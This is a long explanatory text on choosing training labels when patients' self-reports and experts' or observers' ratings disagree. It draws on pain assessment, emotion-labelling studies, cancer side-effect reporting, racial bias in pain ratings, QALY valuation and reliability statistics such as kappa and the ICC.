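One trial can use several types of outcome assessment. In the FDA's hypothetical example of a skin disease, patients report their own pain and itching while clinicians rate the lesions. The company then needs evidence that the lesion ratings correspond to the severity of patients' symptoms. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade would be a poor measure of knee pain by that standard.

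### The case for first-person authority over pain

The most widely used definition of pain, from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), was revised in 2020. It calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies actual or potential tissue damage or feels like an experience that does. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains how a 14-member task force arrived at this wording. The 1979 version had included pain "described in terms of such damage," which seemed to require that the person could speak. Peter Singer and two other philosophers also advised the task force that the old definition confused being in pain with how others can tell that someone is in pain. Under the new definition, pain is the experience itself, and a patient's report, a grimace and a brain scan are all evidence of it.

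The patient's report is usually the best of this evidence, because everyone else has to infer what the patient feels. Activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish pain, and Raja and colleagues give knee osteoarthritis as an example of how pain can differ from what images of the body show. An earlier IASP task force concluded that brain imaging cannot replace what people say about their pain.

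The IASP's 1979 note said that if people regard their experience as pain and report it as they would pain from an injury, others should accept it as pain. A 2019 draft of the new notes said that a person's report "should be accepted as such and respected," but the final version says only that it "should be respected." The change may be a response to public comments on the draft, some of which raised the problem of people misrepresenting pain for gain. The final wording does not declare every report correct, so a researcher can take a report seriously and still ask how accurate it is.

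The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection distinguishes several degrees of authority that a self-report might have. The judgment "I am in pain" is infallible if it cannot be false. It is incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be false, even if it is. A still weaker view compares introspection to looking into a kaleidoscope, where the person holding it has the best view of the pattern but can still misdescribe it. Developers need only this weakest kind of authority, because they are choosing the better of the imperfect sources available.

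In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people are often badly wrong even about what they are experiencing right now. For example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He reflects honestly, finds no anger and denies it, but he thinks she is usually right because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He suspects that people are overconfident about their experiences because nobody proves them wrong. *Introspective Insecurity*, a reply to Schwitzgebel, sets out several ways to defend a more optimistic view of introspection.

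Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to be badly wrong about a vivid pain. He has more doubts about mild pain, which people can confuse with an itch or a tingle, and about how precisely people can locate or describe a pain. Many of his other examples also involve fairly fine distinctions, such as whether joy feels the same every time. The early psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who wanted precise measurements of sensations, reportedly disregarded introspective reports from anyone with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. So developers have more reason to trust a patient's report that pain is mild or severe than to trust the difference between a 62 and a 65 on a 100-point scale.

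People have direct access to their own experience but not to its causes. In a 1977 experiment, participants judged a supposed job applicant and then rated how much various facts had influenced their judgment. Their ratings were often wrong and closely matched the guesses of outsiders. A patient is the best source on how much a knee hurts, but has no special insight into whether the cartilage is causing the pain. People who compare two chatbot answers are probably more reliable about which one they prefer than about why.

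### When the person cannot report

According to the IASP's notes, a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain. The FDA considers reliable self-reports impossible for children aged two or under, so it recommends measuring visible pain behavior, which a parent can record, instead of pain intensity.

The FDA discourages proxy reports, in which someone answers as if they were the patient. Someone who only reads the questions aloud or records the patient's answers is not a proxy. Whether a parent's answer is a proxy report depends on how the question is worded. A parent can count how often a child held their stomach in the past hour, but a parent asked "How severe was your child's pain?" has to guess at a feeling. For an itch treatment tested on children of all ages, the FDA suggests that caregivers report scratching for every child and that children who are old enough also rate their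 own itch. Developers should keep scratching and itch as separate labels, because a child can itch without scratching.

Hospitals use different pain scales for different ages. *Beyond the Ladder*, a toolkit for treating acute pain, recommends scales with drawings of faces for children who can talk. For toddlers it recommends the FLACC scale, on which an observer rates the face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. Newborns need other scales, chosen by gestational age.

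People with dementia gradually lose the ability to report pain, and *Pain in dementia* warns clinicians not to give up on self-reports too early. It cites a suggested cutoff of 18 on the Mini Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, to separate patients who can still report pain from those who cannot. Even in early dementia, most patients cannot match their pain to the length of a line, a common method with other adults. Simple number or word scales work better, and clinicians can switch to yes-or-no questions as the disease progresses. Beyond a certain point, they should add an observer's rating to the patient's answers. However, *The process of pain assessment in people with dementia*, a review of 39 studies in nursing homes, found few attempts to capture patients' own experience of pain.

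PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) is a common observer scale. Australian guidelines recommend it more often than any other scale for patients with cognitive impairment, according to *Limited Australian clinical guidelines for pain assessment in hospitalized older adults*. The observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, sounds such as moaning, facial expression, body language and how hard the patient is to console. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* treats a total of 2 or more out of 10 as probable pain and a total of 1 as a warning sign.

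Patients who can report their pain often rate it from 0 to 10, the same range as PAINAD, so a developer might combine the two sets of scores in the training data. A 4 would then be a judgment about a feeling in some records and a tally of visible signs in others, and fear or breathlessness could also produce those signs. Other observer scales also count signs that can have causes other than pain. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* lists aggression, changes in sleep and confusion among the accepted signs of pain, and dementia can cause all of these without any pain. *Assessing Pain Research* points out that the patient may also have no way to dispute an observer's rating.

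*Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* describes existing models that estimate pain from the faces of newborns and people with dementia. If observers supplied the labels for such a model, high accuracy means only that the model agrees with observers. The model can still be useful when nobody is available to watch the patient, provided that its developers call the target "pain behavior" rather than "pain".

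### What outsiders miss in other people's emotions

Observers have to label an infant's emotions, but most datasets for recognizing emotion also rely on outsiders' labels, even though the writers and speakers could have reported their own emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how much this matters. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts from the past year. For each post, participants ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral."

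Six other people then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

The study scored these labels by precision and recall. Suppose that authors marked 100 posts as sad and annotators marked 50, of which 25 were among the authors' 100. Precision is the share of the annotators' labels that match the authors' (25 of 50, or 0.5). Recall is the share of the authors' labels that the annotators found (25 of 100, or 0.25). The F1 score combines the two:

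F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 0.33, where a perfect match would give 1. Li and colleagues calculated the scores for each emotion and then averaged them across emotions.

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a similar background to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
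| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The language models did better overall because they found more of the emotions the authors had ticked. Their precision was no higher than that of people with similar backgrounds, and about six in ten of the models' labels did not match the author's. Those people did at least as well as the models on sadness, grief and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

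All the annotators did well on posts with explicit wording, such as "thank you" for gratitude, but had trouble when the text did not state the emotion. One person introduced a pet dove by name and species, with a smiley, and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Newer models might score higher than those in the study, but they still could not identify feelings that the post gave no sign of.

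The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. On at least half of the posts, the majority vote of the annotators with different backgrounds matched none of the author's labels. But three people choosing from 28 overlapping options may not agree on any label. Each author labeled their posts only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own answers a week later. That level of agreement would be a fairer upper limit for the scores than 1.

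Li and colleagues present their results as evidence about authors' private states, but they asked authors what each post expressed, not what they had felt when writing it. The study therefore shows that outsiders often misread what an author believes a post conveys. It does not measure how well outsiders detect the author's feelings, which could be harder still, since people do not put everything they feel into a post.

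How much outsiders miss depends on the setting. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) uses 2,148 customer service chats from 179 participants, who labeled the emotions in their own first conversation. Outsiders' labels often differed from the participants' own, but came closest for neutral messages, gratitude and anger. In Li and colleagues' study, by contrast, "neutral" was among the hardest labels for everyone. Most customer service messages are neutral, whereas some people chose "neutral" for their own social media posts when the text sounded emotional.

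### Testing models trained on observers' labels

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained speech and text models on part of a 237-hour collection of podcast recordings, in which observers had rated arousal, from calm to excited, and valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. They then compared the models' predictions for other recordings with the speakers' own ratings.

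Their measure, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), is

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

where x is the model's prediction and y is the speaker's rating. The covariance, cov(x, y), is large when the two rise and fall together. A CCC of 1 means that every prediction matches exactly, and 0 means no relationship. Ordinary correlation ignores predictions that are consistently too high, but the last term in the denominator lowers the CCC for them.

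Speakers gave 273 unscripted monologues and rated them immediately afterward. The speech model scored 0.48 for arousal against observers' labels but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. The text models scored above 0.6 for pleasantness against observers' labels and about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

A better network would probably not have helped much. The observers' own ratings, averaged over each monologue, had a CCC of −0.18 with the speakers' ratings for arousal and 0.35 for pleasantness. So the models predicted the speakers' reports about as well as one could expect given the labels they were trained on.

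The near-zero result for arousal does not hold for all speech. On a second dataset, made up of acted conversations, the podcast-trained speech model reached 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for pleasantness against the speakers' own reports. These speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, which put them partly in the position of an observer. El-Tawil and colleagues think this explains the closer match, though acting may also make emotions easier to hear.

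Predictions of pleasantness were much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. The language model gpt-oss-20B rated the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5. Its predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 on the most significant monologues and 0.7 on the most significant acted samples. One level down, the CCC was 0.49 for monologues and 0.65 for acted samples. It was close to zero for monologues with the lowest ratings.

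This is promising, but there are two reasons for caution. First, gpt-oss-20B made both the ratings and these predictions, so it may have rated passages as significant partly because their emotion was obvious to it. Other models also did better on the significant passages, but they may have found obvious emotion easier to read as well. Second, the CCC tends to rise when the true values are more spread out. If significant passages contain more very happy and very unhappy speech, the score could improve without the typical error shrinking. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and pleasantness, but this does not rule out a wider spread, because extremes in both directions would cancel out.

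### Five targets and who can observe them

The same questions apply outside medicine and emotion research. Some everyday names for targets cover several constructs, each best judged by a different observer.

| Target | Who can observe it | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | A radiologist, from an image | Expert label, checked against a later or more detailed scan |
| Pain | The person in pain | Self-report, or a separate measure of pain behavior if the person cannot report |
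| Sadness in a post | The writer, for what they felt or meant; readers, for how the post comes across | Self-report or third-party labels, depending on the model's purpose |
| Offense | The person who received the remark, for whether it offended them | Self-report, or reports from a sample of people if the target is how a group would react |
| Correct drug dose | Nobody directly | Measured outcomes, including the patient's report of relief and side effects |

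Self-reports are poor labels for conditions that people cannot observe in themselves. A person with a fracture, for example, feels pain and may see swelling but cannot see the break.

What developers need to measure about sadness depends on the model's purpose. To offer help to distressed users, they need to measure how the writer feels. Readers' labels are the right target for a model that keeps gloomy posts out of people's feeds, because the aim is to filter posts by how readers will take them.

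For offense, developers also have to distinguish between whether a remark hurt someone and whether it broke a platform's policy. Only the recipient can report being hurt, while a trained moderator can judge whether the remark broke the policy. Who should have the authority to write that policy is a separate question from who can observe the harm.

The correct dose is the hardest of the five because it depends on how the same patient would have done on a different dose, which nobody can observe. A pharmacist can still check a dose against guidelines, a laboratory can measure the drug in the patient's blood, and the patient can describe relief and side effects. Medical records contain the dose the doctor chose, which is a convenient label, but a model trained on it learns to predict what doctors prescribe, including their mistakes.

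## Finding out why experts and affected people disagree

Suppose a patient rates her pain after surgery at 6 out of 10 and the nurse records a 3. Only the patient feels the pain, so her number is the natural label for it. But a developer who drops the nurse's number without finding out why it differs may lose useful information. Averaging the two only makes sense if both are noisy measurements of the same thing.

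When a patient and a nurse rate the patient's pain differently, the gap could be random error. If someone asked again ten minutes later, the patient might say 5 and the nurse 4. They could be rating different things, if the nurse is thinking about how easily the patient can cough and turn over. The nurse could lack information, because the patient lay still and said nothing while the nurse was in the room. One of them could be making a systematic error, if the nurse underrates everyone's pain or the patient exaggerates to get medication sooner. Or they could agree on what the patient feels but disagree on how bad that is, which is a difference in values.

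| Cause | How it shows in the data | What it implies for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Differences fall on both sides and change when people rate again | Average several ratings from the more practical source |
| Different constructs | Both sources are stable, but they predict different outcomes | Pick the construct the model is for, or keep two separate labels |
| Different information | The gap shrinks once the less informed source learns the missing facts | Use the better-informed source, or inform the raters before they label |
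| Systematic error on one side | The gap leans one way, overall or for some groups, and an independent outcome favors the other source | Correct the source or replace it |
| Different values | The sources agree on the facts and still give different scores | Decide whose values should count, and say so openly |

### Four tests for telling the causes apart

If S is the self-report and E the expert label on the same scale, the gap between them is

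S − E = (Tₛ − Tₑ) + (Bₛ − Bₑ) + (eₛ − eₑ)

Expert labels and self-reports each depend on what the source is trying to score, its systematic error and its random error. Missing information adds to the errors, while a difference in values changes what the source is trying to score. Developers can't work out these three unknowns for both sources from one observed gap, so they have to change one thing at a time.

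Developers can start by repeating the ratings before the patient's condition changes and by asking a second expert. In Atkinson, Li and colleagues (2011), two clinicians independently rated each of 393 cancer patients at the same visit. Repeated ratings also show how much agreement to expect between experts and patients. If the self-reports have a reliability of 0.8 and the expert labels 0.5, and their random errors are unrelated, the two cannot be expected to correlate above √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if they measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then need little further explanation. Developers should also check the average gap between the two sets of ratings, because correlation doesn't reveal whether one group consistently rates higher than the other.

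The next step is to regress the gap on group membership:

S − E = a + b × group + error

Here a is the average gap in the comparison group, and b is how much larger the gap is in the other group. The group can be patients of one race, sex or language, or a type of rater, such as junior doctors. If b is clearly different from zero, random error alone is not the cause, but the regression does not show which source is responsible. For example, the racial gap in the knee data was consistent with both an inadequate grade and pain from outside the knee.

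To test whether missing information explains the disagreement, developers can give experts the facts they lacked and ask them to rate again. Some experts should rate again without the new facts, because people change their answers on a second attempt anyway. The facts should not include the patient's own score, which experts might copy. Telling a nurse that the patient woke four times in the night, for example, is more informative. If the gap persists, asking both groups what their ratings mean can reveal whether they were rating different things.

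Last, developers can check both sources against a third criterion, such as a later test result:

outcome = a + b × S + c × E + error

If b and c both clearly differ from zero, each source contains information the other lacks. The outcome has to suit the construct, since a rating can capture pain well without predicting death. It also has to be independent of both sources, which can be difficult to arrange.

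### How far clinicians underestimate pain

A 2018 review compiled 80 studies, covering 20,496 patients, in which patients and professionals had rated the same pain within 24 hours. It counted a difference only if it was at least a tenth of the scale. Professionals gave lower ratings than patients in 62 studies and higher ratings in one, and the other 17 found no difference. Of the 11 high-quality studies, ten found underestimation. Random error would have produced about as many studies showing overestimation as underestimation.

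The review also found that the gap tends to widen as pain gets worse. The gap may really widen, but random error can produce the same pattern. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* compared ratings for 243 patients. Clinicians' scores matched the patient's pain score in 55% of cases, were lower in 29% and higher in 16%. Among the 60 patients who reported moderate to severe pain, clinicians' scores were lower in 90%.

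The 90% figure partly reflects how the researchers selected those patients. A group selected for high self-reported scores will include some patients whose scores were high by chance, and clinicians have little room to score them higher. Selecting cases by clinicians' high scores would have the opposite effect. The 29% to 16% split across all patients is therefore better evidence that clinicians tend to score pain lower than patients do, although the patients with high self-reported scores most need someone to notice their pain.

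Experts often underestimate patients' pain, but not always. *Nurses' Assessments Versus Patients' Self-Assessments of Postoperative Pain* found a typical pain rating of 3 from nurses and 4 from patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Saying that clinicians "underestimate" pain also assumes that the patient's rating is correct. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* cites research in which patients with foot and ankle problems reported more pain to the surgeon than to the nurse, perhaps to get treated sooner. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, by contrast, one participant described reporting less pain because the doctor presumably knew better. So there is strong evidence that clinicians tend to rate pain too low, but the gap between their ratings and patients' ratings doesn't directly measure the clinicians' error.

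### Side effects in cancer trials

Cancer trials are useful for studying disagreement because clinicians and patients often report the same side effects separately. Clinicians normally use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a US government scale that runs from 0 (no side effect) to 5 (death), with 3 meaning severe.

Filis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity*, compared these grades with questionnaires from 1,566 women in a chemotherapy trial in Sweden, Germany and Austria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

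κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports the symptom. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows whether each side reported any symptom, for one of the trial's two treatment groups midway through treatment.

| Symptom | Neither reported it | Clinician only | Patient only | Both | Kappa |
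|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhea | 495 | 27 | 95 | 49 | 0.35 |
| Nausea | 149 | 76 | 155 | 287 | 0.29 |
| Vomiting | 522 | 55 | 64 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Pain | 310 | 95 | 145 | 108 | 0.20 |
| Mouth problems | 95 | 37 | 265 | 267 | 0.13 |
| Fatigue | 38 | 73 | 129 | 413 | 0.09 |

Fatigue has the lowest kappa even though clinicians and patients agreed on 69% of cases. Both sides reported fatigue so often that chance would have given 66% agreement, so kappa is only (0.69 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.09. Kappa is therefore a poor measure of how careful clinicians were when a symptom is very common or very rare. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* found kappas between 0 and 0.15 for 12 symptoms. Agreement was higher on a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, but still poor to moderate for most of them.

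The two middle columns are more helpful for finding out why clinicians and patients disagree. For vomiting, the disagreements split almost evenly (55 and 64), as random error would produce. For diarrhea, patients alone reported it more than three times as often as clinicians alone. Filis and colleagues write that clinicians graded symptoms higher than patients did in fewer than 5% of observations. That is hard to reconcile with these counts, in which clinicians alone recorded nausea in 11% of these patients and pain in 14%.

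Part of the disagreement may come from the different periods each side described. Clinicians covered the whole two- or three-week treatment cycle, while patients covered only the past week. A patient whose nausea had passed could correctly answer "not at all" while the clinician correctly recorded nausea. The longer period should have made clinicians report more symptoms overall, so it cannot explain why they reported fewer.

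In the mouth results, clinicians and patients were more clearly rating different things. Clinicians graded mucositis, an inflammation of the lining of the mouth, while the questionnaire asked patients about a dry mouth. On the full severity scales, clinicians gave lower grades than patients in 53% to 71% of these comparisons, the largest gap for any symptom. A woman can have a dry mouth without inflammation, so this gap is poor evidence that clinicians missed something. A developer who merged the two columns into one "mouth" label would train a model on a mixture of the two conditions.

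Missing information probably explains much of the rest of the disagreement. A doctor learns about insomnia, for example, only by asking or being told. In *Disagreement between patient‐ and physician‐reported outcomes on symptomatic adverse events*, a study of about 127 people with advanced bowel cancer, 67 patients reported insomnia four weeks into treatment and physicians recorded it for two. For breathlessness the counts were 54 and one, and for fatigue 115 and 47. In the ovarian cancer study, the share of all patients who reported a symptom that their physician had not recorded was 13% for vomiting, 67.5% for fatigue and 57% for rashes. Rashes are visible, so physicians do not always record even the symptoms they could see.

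Physicians are less likely to miss more severe symptoms. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) pooled three randomized trials with 1,090 patients. Depending on the side effect, physicians missed between 41% and 74% of the cases patients reported. They still missed between 13% and 50% of the cases patients had marked "very much."

*Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, a recent study, followed 122 patients in routine care and compared their reports of severe side effects with their clinicians' reports. In 28 of the 2,076 comparisons, the patient or the clinician recorded a severe side effect, and in 27 of those 28 the other did not. The overall disagreement rate was only 1.3% because severe side effects were rare.

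Such gaps can change which treatment looks better. *Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* examined 207 randomized trials and found that patients' reports and clinicians' side-effect data pointed to different conclusions in 133 of them. In 104 of those, only the patients' reports favored the experimental treatment. Some of this disagreement could also arise because the two sources measure different things. A questionnaire about well-being can pick up relief from a shrinking tumor, while a list of side effects records only harm.

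### Which source predicts later events

In *Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians*, Basch, Jia and colleagues applied the third-criterion test to 163 lung cancer patients receiving chemotherapy. Patients and clinicians separately reported six symptoms and rated the patient's overall functioning at an average of 11 visits over a year. During the study, 67 patients died.

Basch and colleagues found that clinicians' ratings of fatigue, nausea, constipation and functioning were associated with death and emergency visits, while patients' ratings of the same items were not. But patients' symptom reports matched their daily health more closely than clinicians' reports did, as measured by a general question and the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The researchers conclude that the two perspectives are complementary. Clinicians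 seem to grade partly how medically serious a symptom is, while patients grade how it feels.

That reading is reasonable, but neither criterion was fully independent. Patients also filled in the EQ-5D, so a habit of choosing high or low answers would make their two sets of reports agree. Clinicians can send a patient to the emergency room, which ties their ratings to that outcome. Death is a more independent criterion, but missing data could bias the result. Patients submitted reports at 80% of visits and clinicians at 95%. If patients skipped the questionnaire when they felt worst, their reports would predict death less well than complete reports would.

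*Prognostic value of patient-reported outcomes for survival*, a later study of lung cancer, found by contrast that 15 of 25 patient-reported measures, taken before treatment, predicted survival better than the physician's rating of functioning. Breathlessness and physical functioning were the best predictors. The comparison somewhat favored the patients' reports, because the physician's rating took only two values among these patients, and a finer scale can distinguish between patients who share a rating. Together, the studies don't show that clinicians are generally better at predicting survival.

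The disagreement itself may also be informative, since the bowel cancer study linked it to a poorer prognosis. This is a good reason to store both ratings even when only one is the training target.

### Giving clinicians the patients' reports

If clinicians miss symptoms because nobody tells them, passing on patients' reports should improve care. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) note in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring* that clinicians miss up to half of symptoms in advanced cancer. Their trial at a single cancer center randomly assigned patients to report symptoms electronically or receive usual care.

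According to *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer*, 75% of the reporting group were alive after a year, compared with 69% of the others. With longer follow-up, survival was 31.2 months in the reporting group and 26.0 months in the other group. The review also describes a second trial with a survival gain of seven months and a third with no significant difference.

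The newest and broadest test is PRO-TECT, which UNC Lineberger's *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life* describes as a randomized trial with 1,191 patients at 52 community practices in 26 US states. The trial found no difference in survival, but patients who reported their symptoms went longer before their first emergency visit. HealthDay's *Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring Aids Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (2025) reports a 6.1% reduction in emergency visits.

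PRO-TECT deserves more weight than the earlier trial on survival because it covered many ordinary practices instead of one specialist center. But survival is a demanding test of whether the reports are accurate, because a care team can learn that a patient is nauseated and treat the nausea without changing the course of the cancer. The delay in emergency visits suggests that care teams learned something useful from the reports. However, clinicians in the trials did not rate the symptoms again after reading the reports, so the trials don't show how much of the gap comes from missing information.

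### Racial bias in pain ratings

The gap between patients' and physicians' pain ratings also differs by race. *When race matters* (2007), a study of primary care patients and their own physicians, found that physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of others. According to its summary, physicians were twice as likely to underestimate Black patients' pain, but the percentages give a ratio of 1.4, so "twice" probably refers to odds.

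This is the simplest form of the regression test, and as usual, it cannot distinguish between physicians judging Black patients' pain differently and Black patients using the scale differently from other patients. An experiment can isolate the physicians' judgment by changing only the patient's race and keeping the rest of the case the same.

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) did this with 222 White medical students and residents in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*. Each participant read two invented cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment, which the researchers checked against the advice of ten experienced physicians. Participants then judged 15 statements about biological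 differences between Black and White people. Eleven of the statements were false, including one that Black people's blood coagulates more quickly.

About half the participants rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. But only 14% of second-year students and 4% of residents agreed that Black people have less sensitive nerve endings, the statement closest to the belief that Black patients feel less pain. The study therefore doesn't show that half of medical trainees hold that belief, though people often cite it as evidence that they do.

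The patient's race had no overall effect on the pain ratings. Participants who held more of the false beliefs (one standard deviation above average) rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the White patient's, while those who held fewer rated it 0.48 points higher. The first group's treatment recommendations were also 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient, while the second group's showed no significant difference.

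A developer who averaged all 222 sets of ratings would find almost no racial gap and might conclude that the labels are unbiased. The gap appears only when the regression includes a characteristic of the raters. If a few people labeled most of the data, their bias could end up in the model. So developers should record who supplied each label and check whether the labels vary with the raters' characteristics as well as the patients'.

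The experiment is limited as evidence about experts. Only 28 participants were residents, and the researchers measured false beliefs instead of assigning them, so something else about the participants who held them may have caused the bias. Unexpectedly, the difference arose because participants with more false beliefs gave the White patient higher ratings, while ratings of the Black patient varied little. Because the patients were invented, there are no self-reports to show which ratings were more accurate.

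A follow-up, *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), makes a simple link from belief to bias less likely. It covers the non-White trainees from the same study. These trainees held the false beliefs about as often as the White trainees, but the beliefs did not predict racial bias in their ratings. The sample was smaller, though a direct comparison of the two groups also found a significant difference.

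Racial bias in judging pain may partly reflect assumptions about status and hardship. In six experiments, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that both Black and White Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. The last two experiments traced this to assumptions about status and hardship rather than race itself. A regression on race alone could therefore miss a similar bias against poor White patients.

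Treatment records can carry the same bias into a training set. Hoffman and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74% of White patients, although both groups reported similar pain. A model trained on such prescriptions would learn to recommend painkillers less often for Black patients than for White patients with similar pain.

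### When patients and the public value health differently

Some disagreements remain even when everyone knows the facts. Health economists have argued for decades about whether patients or the general public should score how bad a health state is. The scores feed into the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which many health systems use to compare treatments. A treatment's benefit in QALYs depends on the years of life it adds and the score for people's health during those years, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

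The time trade-off is a common way to get the value. Respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the health state being valued. If the answer is six, the value is 6/10, or 0.6.

Patients often rate life with their condition higher than people who only imagine having it do. Suppose patients rate a condition at 0.6, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and the public rates it at 0.4. A cure then gains 0.4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year by the patients' ratings and 0.6 by the public's. A drug that extends life by a year without improving the condition gains 0.6 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 0.4 by the public's. Using patients' ratings can therefore make it harder to justify paying for a cure and easier to justify paying for a drug that extends life.

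Supporters of public values argue that the public pays for the health system and that anyone might need it. They also argue that patients have an interest in how their own condition scores, and that asking one broad population about every condition keeps the scores comparable. Supporters of patients' values reply that the public is guessing. Someone imagining blindness tends to think about the shock of losing sight rather than daily life five years later. Fear of disability, or prejudice against disabled people, can lower the public's scores further.

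Adaptation is the hardest point because people can give the same high rating for different reasons, and the rating alone does not show which one applies. A man who uses a wheelchair may rate his health highly because he has rearranged his home and found work he likes. That is a real improvement, which the public fails to foresee. A woman with chronic pain may give the same rating because she has forgotten what life without pain was like, so her rating understates how much a cure would help her. Some patients may also have changed how they use the scale.

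National guidelines mostly call for health-state values from the general public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, takes this approach, as do the guidelines in Canada and the Netherlands. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people who are in the health state being valued. Swedish researchers have produced such values by asking survey respondents to score their own current health.

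In both approaches, patients usually describe their own health. In a trial, they fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, and the dispute is about whose values should be used to turn their answers into a single score. Better information can narrow the disagreement, for instance if members of the public hear from patients before giving their own valuations. But there is no third criterion for how much a year without pain is worth compared with a longer life, or for who should decide that when the money is shared.

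Developers can likewise ask affected people to describe what happened to them, ask whoever has the authority to set priorities how much each outcome should count, and store the answers separately. If the priorities change, developers can recalculate the training target without asking the affected people again.

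## Testing how reliable and valid each source is

Developers who have expert labels and self-reports for the same cases can estimate how much random and systematic error each source contains. They can detect random error by repeating the measurement, but they need a different kind of test to find systematic error.

### Measuring reliability

Test–retest reliability is how closely a source agrees with itself on a second occasion. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same case. The interval between test and retest must be short enough that the patient's condition stays the same and long enough that the patient forgets the first answers. De Groot, Favejee and colleagues (2008) waited two to three weeks when they tested a translation of the KOOS questionnaire in *The Dutch version of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score*.

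For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance of errors)

An ICC of 1 means all the variation in scores comes from real differences between patients, and 0 means all of it comes from error. Among 53 Dutch patients with moderate osteoarthritis, pain scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points, and the typical error in a single score was 9 points. Error therefore made up about 9²/25², or 13%, of the variance, which gives an ICC of 0.87. The ICC was 0.80 both for patients with mild disease and for those who had had a second knee replacement.

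*The simplified Chinese version of the Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcomes Score* reports a higher ICC, 0.93, for 128 patients who answered again after five to seven days. Their average pain score rose by 3.5 points between the two tests, but the study used a form of the ICC that normally ignores a shift affecting everyone equally. De Groot and colleagues used a form that counts such a shift as error. Anyone comparing published ICCs should check which form the researchers chose.

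A reliable questionnaire can still be imprecise for one person. *Construct validity and reliability of the Finnish version* found an ICC of 0.83 to 0.86 for pain and two other KOOS scores. Across all five KOOS scores, a single patient's result had to change by 17 to 34 points to exceed measurement error. For the group average, a change of 2 to 4 points was enough, because random errors mostly cancel out.

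Published reliability results for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade vary much more. In *Osteoarthritis Classification Scales*, Wright, Ross and colleagues (2014) had three orthopedic surgeons independently grade X-rays from 632 patients about to have a second operation on a knee ligament. The ICC was 0.38 for X-rays taken with the leg straight and 0.54 with the knee bent. Earlier studies they cite found values between 0.51 and 0.89.

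Other studies of the grade use Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance mentioned earlier in connection with the cancer trials. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between grades 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less, and if the penalty grows with the square of the distance between grades, the result is close to an ICC. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* gives a kappa of 0.7 for the grades in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the cohort behind the knee pain model. *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance for Radiographic Evaluation* (2024) found 0.77 among 11 radiologists and orthopedists who graded 225 X-rays from three European centers.

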